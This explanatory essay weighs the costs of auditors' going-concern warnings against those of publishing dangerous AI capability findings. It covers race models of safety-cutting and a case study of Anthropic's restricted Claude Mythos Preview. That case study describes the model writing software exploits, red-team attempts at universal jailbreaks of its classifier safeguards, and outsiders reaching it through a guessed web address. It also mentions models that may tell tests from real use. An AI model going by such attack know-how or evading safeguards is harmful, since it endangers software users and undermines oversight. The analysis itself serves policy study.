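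Better evidence of unspoken doubt comes from First Republic, a bank that relied on wealthy customers with large uninsured deposits. KPMG gave it a clean audit report on February 28, 2023. By the end of March, the bank had lost about $100 billion in deposits. In April, KPMG reviewed the bank's own analysis of whether it could survive, which implied that it would fail if it lost more than another $10 billion over the next year. One partner wrote in the margin that the bank needed to document better why such a loss was not probable. The next day, the lead partner told First Republic's board only that the review was "an open item". The bank published its quarterly results on April 24 without mentioning any doubt, and failed a week later. KPMG was not auditing those results, and the lead partner said he would not have approved the analysis without changes. But he acknowledged that he never told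 the board he thought the assumptions were a stretch.

The Senate staff took no position on whether KPMG broke auditing standards, and noted that no regulator had blamed KPMG for the failures in its review. The regulators blamed the banks' management, and in many cases admitted that they themselves had been too slow. In October 2025, a judge let the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, proceed with a lawsuit against SVB's former executives and directors, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Ex-SVB Executives Must Face FDIC Lawsuit Over Bank’s Failure* (2025).

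SVB's investors are suing KPMG. On August 5, 2026, in *In re SVB Financial Group Securities Litigation*, the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed them to add a fraud claim to an earlier claim that KPMG's audit reports contained false statements. At this stage a judge must treat the investors' factual allegations as true, so the ruling is not a finding that KPMG committed fraud. The new claim centres on whether SVB was able to hold its bonds to maturity. The investors allege a commercial motive, not a fear of causing a run. They say KPMG learned during the 2022 audit that SVB planned to invite rival bids for the work, and then tried to win the bank's favour to keep the job.

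### What silence costs

The failures of three KPMG clients, SVB, First Republic and Signature Bank, wiped out $54 billion in shares and bonds. A warning would not have saved most of that money, because prices would have fallen when it was published. The investors clearly hurt by KPMG's silence were those who bought after its clean audit reports and would not have done so otherwise.

An auditor's silence may also hurt investors in other companies. *Information Transfer of Bankruptcy Announcements* (Casterella, Desir and colleagues, 2020) reports that when a company goes bankrupt, the shares of other companies in its industry fall significantly more if the bankrupt company had not received a going-concern opinion. They fall even more if the auditor that gave no warning was one of the largest firms. One explanation is that investors lose faith in the clean audit reports of similar companies.

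But bankruptcies without a warning are often sudden, and their causes may threaten the whole industry. The result for large auditors doesn't rule this out, since they tend to audit large companies, whose failures may reveal more about an industry. An opinion might also have lowered rivals' share prices when it came out, months before the bankruptcy. In that case, the opinion would have affected the timing of rivals' losses more than their size.

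If auditors never warn about banks, the greater harm to banks may be that depositors learn nothing from a clean report. Suppose two banks out of ten are weak. If depositors trust auditors to identify them, the other eight can point to their clean reports when a rumour starts. But if depositors think auditors would never give a warning, they can only assume that each bank has a one-in-five chance of being weak, and a panic about one can spread to all ten. A member of the committee told the House of Lords in the 2012 debate that without the going-concern test, banks could not attract investors or fund their daily business. The test can only give investors that reassurance if it is possible for a bank to fail it.

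### Warning the authorities in private

The committee proposed that auditors tell the supervisor what they could not safely tell the public. Britain had tried this before in the Banking Act 1987, which followed the collapse of Johnson Matthey Bankers in 1984. The Act protected auditors from legal action for breach of confidence if they gave the supervisor information about a bank, and it gave the Treasury a reserve power to make them do so.

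The committee said the arrangement had worked well until 1997, when supervision passed from the Bank of England to the FSA. It relied partly on the memoirs of Nigel Lawson, who was chancellor when the Act was passed and was a member of the committee. Two notable banks, BCCI and Barings, collapsed under the old arrangement, so it was no guarantee of safety. But the contact clearly did dwindle afterwards, even for the banks that taxpayers later had to rescue:

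| Meetings between the FSA and the auditor | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Rock (PwC) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| HBOS (KPMG) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| RBS (Deloitte) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The committee called this a "dereliction of duty" by both sides. The Bank of England and the FSA proposed a code of practice, but the committee wanted a law, perhaps requiring quarterly meetings about every bank whose failure could endanger the system.

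Meetings between auditors and regulators do not ensure that either will act on a danger in time. American auditors have less freedom to share a client's information with regulators, but KPMG and the Federal Reserve did meet regularly about SVB. In April 2022 the Federal Reserve told KPMG of "foundational weaknesses" in the bank's risk management, and in January 2023 it raised concerns about SVB's internal auditors. KPMG decided that these problems did not affect its audit, and the Federal Reserve was still preparing its enforcement action when the bank collapsed.

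A private warning also has to come early and reach someone who can commit public money, and that person needs a guarantee ready in case the news leaks. In the case of Northern Rock, PwC warned the FSA only two days before the bank asked the Bank of England for help, and the FSA could supervise banks but not lend to them. News of the help then set off the kind of run that a private warning is supposed to prevent, and the queues ended only after the government guaranteed the deposits.

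Even then, confidentiality protects depositors better than investors, who may keep buying shares on the strength of a clean report while the authorities arrange a rescue. Paul Lee of Hermes, a large bank shareholder, told the committee that he would still welcome confidential talks between auditors and supervisors. The RBS accounts for 2008 suggest that securing state support before disclosing the bank's dependence on it can reduce the problem. Investors still learn about the dependence, though late, and depositors have less reason to run. This works only if the state is willing and able to pay.

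## Whether knowing a rival's capability makes a race more dangerous

If a going-concern opinion does harm, it is mainly by driving lenders away. A dangerous capability finding could do harm by leading rivals to hurry and test less. But rivals who hear nothing may also hurry, because they think they are further behind than they are. Several researchers have tried to work out which effect is larger by modelling a race in which competitors can move faster by cutting back on safety.

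### When the better performer always wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. The team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds.

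A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. Here e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. In equilibrium, no team can do better by changing its own safety level while the others keep theirs.

When all capabilities are public, the leader has to worry only about the runner-up. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. To overtake, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, and that is also its expected payoff if it does so. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e)s. Overtaking is not worthwhile as long as s − Δ is no more than (1 − e)s, so the highest safety level the leader can afford is

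s = Δ / e

or 1, if that is lower. The closer the runner-up, the more safety the leader has to give up to stay ahead.

When each team knows only its own capability, it can't react when a rival's capability is close to its own. Strong teams expect to win anyway, so they take more care than weak ones. With n teams, the equilibrium is s = c / (en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1.

Suppose two teams are bitterly hostile (e = 1) and capabilities range from 0 to 2. The leading team has a capability of 1.5. If it knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of 0.75, regardless of the rival's capability. If capabilities are public, its safety level equals its lead over the rival.

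| Chance of disaster | Close rival (capability 1.4) | Distant rival (capability 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Each team knows only its own capability | 25% | 25% |
| Both capabilities are public | 90% | 0% |

Disclosure is disastrous for the close pair but makes the distant pair safe. Across all possible pairs, making capabilities public raises the average risk from 33 per cent to 42 per cent.

The risk is higher when capabilities are public because safety has a ceiling. A leader's average lead over its rival is half its own capability, so without a ceiling, leaders who know their rival's capability would on average choose the same safety level as leaders who don't. But a lead of 1 is enough for complete safety, and a lead of 1.8 adds no more. Very unequal races therefore don't fully offset the low safety in close ones.

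The risk is lowest, at zero in this example, if the teams don't even know their own capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to this position, since they knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. They call their result an information hazard, meaning harm caused by the spread of true information.

Even in this model, public information is sometimes safer than private information. If enmity falls to 0.5 and the maximum capability to 1, the risk is 56 per cent with private information and 42 per cent with public. Information also matters less when there are more competitors. With five hostile teams and capabilities from 0 to 2, the risk is about 67 per cent with either private or public information, and still 60 per cent with no information.

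### When a small lead may not be enough

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the team with the best score wins for certain, even if it is ahead by a hair. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced that certainty with a probability. They model two states racing for a dangerous military technology, with the same payoffs and the same trade between safety and performance. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, the chance that state A beats state B is

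P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m(k_A − k_B)))

where e is the usual mathematical constant and not enmity. The number m is the decisiveness of the race, or how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. Suppose A leads by 0.1, a tenth of what a state would gain by abandoning safety altogether. It wins 52 per cent of the time if m is 1, 73 per cent if m is 10 and 99 per cent if m is 50. Armstrong and colleagues' model is the extreme case in which m is infinite.

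Decisiveness matters most when the rivals are level. If one of two tied states cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4. Winning instead of losing is worth the enmity times s to it. The price is that its own project becomes riskier by ε, which matters in the half of cases where it wins. The gain and the cost balance when

s = 2 / (m × enmity)

so with full enmity, tied rivals choose complete safety if m is 2 or less, half that if m is 4 and only 0.2 if m is 10.

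Solving the model for the two pairs in the earlier example, with public capabilities and full enmity, gives these risks of disaster:

| Decisiveness (m) | Close rivals (0.1 apart) | Distant rivals (1.1 apart) |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 90% | 0% |
| 10 | 79% | 10% |
| 4 | 50% | 12% |
| 2 | 2% | 7% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

As decisiveness falls, the close rivals quickly stop cutting corners, because doing so now gains them little. The distant pair becomes more dangerous at first. The weaker state takes few precautions, which is harmless if it is bound to lose, but in a less decisive race it sometimes wins by luck. At m = 4, the stronger state chooses complete safety and the weaker state chooses a safety level of only 0.3, so all the danger comes from the weaker state.

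Some experimental evidence suggests that competitors who fall behind take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development*, a 2026 experiment with an idealised AI race, participants who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. They also responded to what their opponent had just done. A developer that learns it is far behind may therefore still be careless with its own models, even if it no longer threatens the leader.

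Emery-Xu and colleagues compared the average risk under public and private information, with enmity at 0.9 and capabilities from 0 to 1.44. Public information was more dangerous only when decisiveness (m) was above about 6, and private information was more dangerous below that. When decisiveness falls, close rivals who know each other's capabilities become much more careful, while a state that doesn't know how close its rival is has less reason to change its behaviour. The working-paper version, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that Armstrong and colleagues' result "only holds under high decisiveness".

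The threshold of 6 is specific to those values of enmity and capability. The model also initially assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser cause one too, both sides took less care, since each benefited less from its own precautions. That version is closer to AI development, where a developer in third place can still release a model that helps someone make a weapon.

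The historical cases that Emery-Xu and colleagues offer are suggestive at best. In the late 1950s, the Soviet Union boasted of missiles it did not have, and the United States, believing itself far behind, hurried to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. Accurate information might have prevented that build-up, though accumulating missiles is not the same as skimping on safety while inventing them. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the space race after the launch of Sputnik in 1957 as their example of close rivals with public information, and South Africa's secret nuclear weapons, which set off no race, as their example of close rivals with private information. But South Africa was not a close rival of either superpower, so secrecy may have contributed little to the absence of a race.

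The atomic bomb is a better example. American scientists kept working on it partly because they did not know how far Germany had got, and Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail.

### Christiano's case for publishing

In both models, the only people who learn anything are the competitors. Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, argued in 2023 that the most important audience is everyone else. The centre's evaluation team, which later became the independent organisation METR, had asked him to explain why he favoured sharing test results, test tasks and descriptions of what AI agents could and couldn't do. (An agent here is a language model set up to carry out a task in many steps.)

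He accepted that such information would attract investment and speed up research, but thought it would do much more to make people take precautions. A developer that underestimates its model will guard it too lightly, and may wrongly assume that the model can't tell a test from real use. Governments respond to what AI can do, and clear evidence of its capabilities makes a reckless policy harder to defend. He put the benefits at five to ten times the harm from the acceleration, but called this only a wild guess.

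He thought the downside was small partly because the people pushing hardest for progress already knew what their models could do. Outsiders would learn the most, and many of them could slow progress. He also argued that faster progress now would mean somewhat slower progress later, because if companies buy more chips and hire more researchers this year, fewer easy gains remain for next year. For improvements to agents, he guessed that a day of acceleration now would be offset by half a day of slowdown later, though he considered anything from zero to nine-tenths of a day plausible.

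Losing a day now to gain half a day later is worthwhile only if a later day is worth more than two present ones. Christiano thought it would be, since safety researchers could study more realistic failures and governments would be paying attention. But the half-day figure is a guess, and the conclusion depends heavily on it. If only a tenth of a day is regained, a later day has to be worth more than ten present ones.

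Critics raised several objections:

- **Agents may not stay readable.** Christiano welcomed progress on agents because they worked through steps that people could follow. One critic expected developers to train them end to end on complicated tasks instead, which would make them much harder to check. Christiano replied that models were gaining a great deal from reasoning in words, and offered to bet that they would gain more. Both turned out to be partly right, since developers now train agents heavily on whole tasks, and the models still do much of their reasoning in words. The critic nevertheless agreed that sharing test results was probably good, because that part of the argument doesn't depend on agents being safe.
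- **Companies may compete for the most alarming score.** Another critic suggested publishing only the best result on each task, without naming the model. A member of the evaluation team answered that it had published how many agents completed each task, which also made models harder to compare.
- **An evaluator may discover a better method.** Testers try hard to get the most out of a model, and one day they could find a technique that developers don't have. Christiano had argued that such ideas rarely stay secret anyway. Several people independently found that models do better when they reason step by step, within two months of the release of OpenAI's GPT-3. That is a reasonable answer for simple techniques, but less so for one that would have taken rivals a year to find.

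A more fundamental doubt is whether anyone would use the warning. Some sceptics of transparency say nobody has a workable plan for when dangerous capabilities arrive. If they are right, publishing has the downside that Christiano accepted and little of the benefit. He expected the information itself to prompt a response, which is a claim about politics that can't be tested with either race model.

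### A warning reveals a danger as well as a lead

The race models treat capability only as an advantage, but a dangerous capability finding also implies a risk for anyone planning to build the same thing. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models both effects. If Laboratory A finds verifiable evidence that its model is dangerous, it decides whether to publish that evidence. If it publishes, defenders take precautions, such as patching software. Laboratory B then decides whether to speed up. B learns from the warning that the danger is real, which makes rushing less attractive, but it also has reason to think A is advanced, which makes catching up more valuable.

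In Ding's invented example, 70 per cent of laboratories with a dangerous finding are advanced. B gains 10 from speeding up if A is advanced and nothing if it isn't. Either way, B loses 3 by speeding up, plus another 3 in expected harm if the danger is real. When the danger is real, B therefore speeds up only if it thinks there is at least a 60 per cent chance that A is advanced. If A had to publish every dangerous finding, B would always speed up, because its expected gain would be 0.7 × 10 − 6 = 1.

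But an advanced laboratory has more to lose if rivals try to catch up, so it keeps quiet more often. A voluntary warning is then weaker evidence that the laboratory is ahead, and B speeds up only some of the time. Auditors distort the published record in a similar way when they don't issue warnings for their most fragile clients.

Each warning lowers the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points through better defences, and raises it by 4 points if B speeds up. Ding varies the reward that A gets for publishing, over and above its own benefit from a lower risk of accidents:

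| | No reward | Moderate reward | Large reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of dangerous findings published | 4% | 21% | 38% |
| Chance that B speeds up after a warning | 11% | 61% | 100% |
| Average effect of a warning on accident risk | −2.5 points | −0.6 points | +1.0 points |

The last row is the inducement effect, and its sign depends on why the laboratory published. If A gains only from the lower accident risk, it publishes only if the defences are worth more than the extra risk from B, so voluntary warnings always make accidents less likely. If publishing also brings some other reward, this is no longer guaranteed. A modest reward can still help by leading A to publish findings it would otherwise have withheld, but a large one means that the average warning makes an accident more likely.

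Publicity could be such a reward. Ding mentions that OpenAI's chief executive dismissed Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview as "fear-based marketing". If alarming findings attract customers, a developer's willingness to publish doesn't show that publishing is safe. The guarantee also fails if the developer's own users get most of the protection while strangers bear most of the risk from the rival.

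Ding assumes that B learns about A's progress only through the warning, but rivals often know already. Companies advertise what their models can do, and anyone can test a released model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores companies on what they disclose, found that they share less about risks, where they scored only 32 per cent, than about capabilities. A dangerous capability finding about a released model may therefore tell rivals much more about the danger than about the lead, which should make disclosure safer than in Ding's example.

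A finding about an unreleased model, however, could give rivals a real head start. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), a paper about government AI safety institutes, treats pre-release test results as among the most sensitive information an institute could share, because they might leak to a company's competitors. Once the model is on sale, the same finding could offer rivals little new information.

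Learning about a danger may also encourage rivals to wait. In *AI Safety and Competition* (2026), Choi, Jeon and Menicucci find that the advantage of being first can lead companies to deploy AI too early, but companies may also hold back to learn from a rival's experience. Yet knowing the danger may not stop them. In Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) keep going once the market passes a critical size, even though reaching AGI would on average leave them worse off.

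### Slowing down together

Companies and governments can also respond to a finding by changing the rules of the race. Suppose a government requires both teams in Armstrong and colleagues' close race to keep their safety level at 0.8 or above. The runner-up, 0.1 behind, can no longer overtake by abandoning its precautions. The leader can choose a level of almost 0.9 and still win, so the chance of disaster falls from 90 to about 10 per cent, which is lower than the 25 per cent risk when capabilities were private. If publishing the finding persuades the government to act, disclosure makes the race safer even between close, hostile rivals.

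Companies might also slow down without being forced to. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any time. Once the leading firm's capability runs ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high enough, they can slow to the pace of safety research. In between, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

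Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. Suppose two firms agree to work at half their maximum speed, but each sees the other's progress only when a model is released, six months after the work is done. A firm that secretly works at full speed gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed work before its rival can notice. At intermediate levels of risk, the agreement therefore holds only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator such as METR could shorten the delay by tracking progress inside the companies.

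This is a strong argument for disclosure, but it applies more to regular reports on everyone's progress than to a single alarming result. It also fails when the risk is low, because the firms will then race however transparent they are. Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms already know the level of risk. If they don't, they could conclude from a dangerous capability finding that the risk is higher than they thought, which would make restraint easier to sustain.

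Detecting cheating is useful only if there is still time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) makes this point about agreements between countries, in which a country that advances in secret may end up ahead even after monitors catch it.

### How decisive is the present race?

Nobody seems to have measured decisiveness (m) for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that it is hard to quantify and suggest looking at how certain the competitors are about the path ahead. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb, and it spent heavily on the race. Decisiveness can therefore rise quickly, so a policy of openness that is safe early in a race may become unsafe later.

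In 2023, Emery-Xu and colleagues warned against exaggerating how decisive the AI race is, partly because experts thought human-level AI was decades away. That reason is now out of date. They gave better evidence in a plain-language summary, where they observed that leading laboratories published their capabilities and still invested in safety. This behaviour is hard to explain if the slightest lead settles the race, but the laboratories may have behaved that way because the end of the race still seemed distant.

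Commentators disagree about whether there is a race at all. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that the contest between the United States and China isn't a race and isn't worth running. An article from Australia's Lowy Institute describes it as winner-takes-all, with each side tempted to launch an unsafe system before the other can. Much of the dispute is over the value of winning, which in the models is closer to enmity than to decisiveness. The two are easy to confuse because, when rivals are tied, doubling either enmity or decisiveness (m) halves the safety level, 2 / (m × enmity). But a huge prize does not by itself make a race decisive, since luck may still determine who gets it.

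There is better evidence that AI companies react quickly to each other. Ding cites OpenAI's own account of starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. Rumours were enough to prompt this work, so withholding a formal announcement may not keep a lead secret. We can't infer from this episode whether OpenAI would cut safety testing to catch up with a rival's dangerous model, because a mathematics problem poses no comparable risk.

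To find out whether a warning made a rival speed up, researchers would need to know what the rival had planned before it. Ding recommends comparing the rival's later actions with its existing schedules for computing and releases. Researchers would also have to distinguish a rush to build more capable models from steps that help defenders, such as giving security teams earlier access to a model, because both can look like speeding up.

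## Claude Mythos Preview: a danger announced and a release restricted

On April 7, 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said the model was so good at hacking that Anthropic had no plans to release it to the public. Instead, the company gave access to about 50 organisations whose software much of the world depends on. Nine weeks later, it began selling a model of the same class to the public. The dates are well documented, so we can check whether, after the warning, rivals sped up, methods leaked or anyone lost money, and whether defenders used the time to repair their software.

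### The news came out early

The warning had already leaked. On March 26, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that Anthropic had left a draft of the announcement in a publicly searchable data store with nearly 3,000 other unpublished files. Anthropic blamed human error, closed the store to searches and confirmed that it was testing the model. In the draft, the company called the model "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and predicted a wave of models that would exploit software flaws faster than defenders could respond.

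The leak let rivals, investors and criminals read the substance of the warning 12 days before the official announcement on April 7, so measurements of its effects that begin on that date start too late. The leaked draft shows that Anthropic already planned to give defenders a head start, so the restriction was not a reaction to the leak. But the draft also described the model as expensive to run and not yet ready for general release, so Anthropic may have given up less by holding it back than it would seem.

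### What Anthropic reported and withheld

Anthropic wrote in its main announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding flaws in software and writing exploits, code that turns a flaw into a working attack. The company had used Mythos Preview to find thousands of serious flaws that the software's makers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

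Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) described the tests in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, published the same day. They put a program and its source code in an isolated environment and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. The model then read the code, ran the program and checked whether the flaws it suspected were real. Many copies worked at once, each on a different file, starting with the files the model ranked as most likely to contain a flaw. Another copy screened out trivial reports.

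Two tests compared Mythos Preview with Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In the first, the models tried to write exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla had since patched. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. In the second, the models looked for ways to crash about 1,000 open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read). The researchers graded each crash from level 1, a basic crash, to level 5, complete control of what the program does next.

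| | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working Firefox exploits | 2 | 181 |
| Crashes at levels 1 and 2 | roughly 250 to 275 | 595 |
| Crashes at level 3 | 1 | a few |
| Crashes at level 5 | 0 | 10 |

Minor crashes a little more than doubled, while successful exploits went from almost none to many. That difference later mattered in the argument about whether Anthropic had exaggerated.

Carlini and colleagues also report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a way into a program overnight and had a working exploit by morning. This comes closer to measuring how much the model helps amateur attackers. But it is an anecdote that doesn't include how many overnight attempts failed, and engineers at an AI company are not typical amateurs.

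Anthropic withheld the details of more than 99 per cent of the flaws because the software's makers had not yet patched them, and acknowledged that this made some of its claims hard to verify. To partly remedy this, it published hashes of several withheld documents. A hash is a short string calculated from a file. Nobody can reconstruct the file from it, but once the file is public, anyone can check that the two match. Anthropic promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. A matching hash would prove that Anthropic had the document in April, though not that the model had found the flaw without help.

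One of the disclosed flaws was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, just by connecting to it. The thousand runs that produced this and several dozen other findings cost less than $20,000 in total. Another disclosed flaw was a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. In the main announcement, Anthropic stressed that automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem. It mentioned only in the technical post that the flaw was not critical and would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

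### Fifty organisations, then everyone

Anthropic published the finding but disclosed the details and the model selectively. It named 11 outside partners in Project Glasswing: seven technology companies (Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom), the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

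On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for the Glasswing partners. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 doesn't have the cybersecurity restrictions. In more than 1,000 hours of testing, outside testers working for a reward found no universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards across a wide range of harmful requests. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, made some progress towards one in a brief trial.

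The underlying model was no less capable in June than in April, so the release depended entirely on the safeguards. On June 2, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built strong enough safeguards, but a week later it judged its own to be good enough. Anthropic and outside testers had been attacking those safeguards for weeks, so either the June 2 statement was already out of date or the last few days of testing convinced Anthropic.

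### The charge of marketing

Like OpenAI's chief executive, a critic quoted in Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* suspected a sales pitch. The critic thought the announcement "smells overhyped" because Anthropic was advertising a powerful model that outsiders could not evaluate, and wanted to know under what conditions the model had found the flaws and how much humans had helped. Carlini and colleagues had described the conditions and written that the model found almost all the flaws with no human help after the first prompt, but nobody without access could rerun the test.

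Anthropic came closest to answering this on May 22. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the model's skill with exploits was one of the main reasons for restricting its release. They had been most worried that it could turn flaws into the components of an attack and then combine those into a complete attack.

Some of the evidence comes from testers who do not sell the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks and calls the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. The model completed one of the simulated attacks in full in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten.

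The fullest outside review is *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. It combines about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test exploits, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

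Epoch AI also explains why some sceptics had thought the two models were equal. Some published scores came from an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, but the partners received a stronger version. Other tests had become too easy to show a difference between the models.

Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws than earlier ones. Across 21 organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic was also paying for a great deal of searching, and 3.6 times as many equally productive searches would have produced the same rise in May without a better model.

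Other evidence suggests that earlier models were already good at this. AISLE, a start-up, claims that some small models that anyone can download recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased, though recognising a known flaw may be easier than finding an unknown one. When Mythos Preview examined curl, one of the most heavily checked programs, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. Epoch AI takes this to mean that older AI tools had already found what there was to find. If so, curl is a poor test for comparing models, because even a much better one would have found little more.

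In April, Carlini and colleagues wrote that human experts had agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 per cent of 198 reports. Anthropic later reported that by May 22, people had checked 1,752 open-source flaws that the model rated high or critical. Of these, 91 per cent were real, but only 62 per cent were as serious as the model had rated them. At that rate the scan would still yield nearly 3,900 serious flaws, which supports the claim of "thousands", but the model's ratings overstated the danger.

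The warning was therefore well founded about exploits but weaker about finding flaws. It could be accurate and still serve as good advertising. Keeping a product off the market for nine weeks usually costs money, so the delay is some evidence that the warning was sincere, though weaker evidence if the model was too expensive to sell widely anyway. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin put his own view at "50/50" after critics said his organisation, 80,000 Hours, had helped give an exaggerated impression.

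### Rivals were already at work

OpenAI was already developing models with strong cybersecurity capabilities before news of Mythos leaked. In February 2026, it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classed as having "high capability" in cybersecurity. Around the beginning of April, a few days after the leak, the website SmarterX reported that OpenAI had finished pre-training its next model, codenamed Spud. Pre-training, the first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, normally takes far longer than a few days, so OpenAI had probably started it before the leak.

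GPT-5.5 was already out by June 11, when Epoch AI published its review. If Spud became GPT-5.5, as seems likely, the warning did not start that project. The warning could still have led OpenAI to release the model sooner or test it less, but we would need OpenAI's earlier schedule to find out. GPT-5.5 also did not fully catch up with Mythos Preview, whose April version Epoch AI thought was much better at developing exploits.

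The AI Security Institute thought models comparable to Mythos Preview were probably not far behind, according to The Decoder. On June 2, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have them within 6 to 12 months. In the race models, rivals are most tempted to cut corners when the lead is small and public, if the race is decisive enough.

Three of the named partners, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, also build AI models, so Glasswing gave some of Anthropic's competitors a much closer look at Mythos Preview than the announcement did. Anthropic needed these companies to fix flaws because they maintain so much of the world's software.

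Not everything that rivals did was a step in the race. OpenAI also put money into finding flaws, through a programme called Daybreak.

### A guessed web address

The restriction failed on the first day. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), published on April 21, reports that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to the model on April 7 and had been using it regularly since. They got in through a contractor's systems by guessing the model's web address, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. Arab News's *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) reports that they did not use it for cybersecurity. Anthropic investigated and said it had found no evidence that the intrusion affected its core systems.

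These users may have learned from the publicity that there was something worth looking for. But the model's name had been public since March, and a model at a guessable address would have been unsafe even if it had been kept secret. The episode is better evidence about selective disclosure than about public warnings. A dangerous model's safety depends on more contractors and passwords as more organisations receive it, and Anthropic later quadrupled the number of partners.

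Carlini and colleagues published their methods, but there was little in them for a rival to copy, since their prompt amounted to a request to find a security flaw. The model was harder to obtain. AISLE came closest to reproducing the findings with much weaker models, but its result concerned recognising flaws rather than exploiting them.

### Who gained and who lost

Shares in the American security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks fell after the leak and rose after the official announcement. ShareCompare (2026) reported that by mid-afternoon in London on March 27, both had fallen by about 5.5 per cent, and shares in Tenable by 8.3 per cent. Webull's *Anthropic Locks Down Claude Mythos Over Hack Risk* reported that after the announcement, CrowdStrike rose 6.2 per cent in a day and Palo Alto nearly 5 per cent.

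Investors had learned of much the same danger both times. In April, though, Anthropic had also named both companies as partners, so the model looked more like a reason to buy their services than a replacement for them. By the end of May, each company's shares had risen more than 70 per cent since April, which *Mythos rejuvenated the cybersecurity sector* credits to the model. Some of this was probably a recovery, because security shares had fallen earlier in the year on fears that AI would undercut all software companies. An analyst at the investment bank Jefferies thought the buying was premature.

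These price changes show that a dangerous capability finding can hurt companies that had nothing to do with the model, and that the damage can reverse within days, but they are not evidence that the named partners' customers were any safer.

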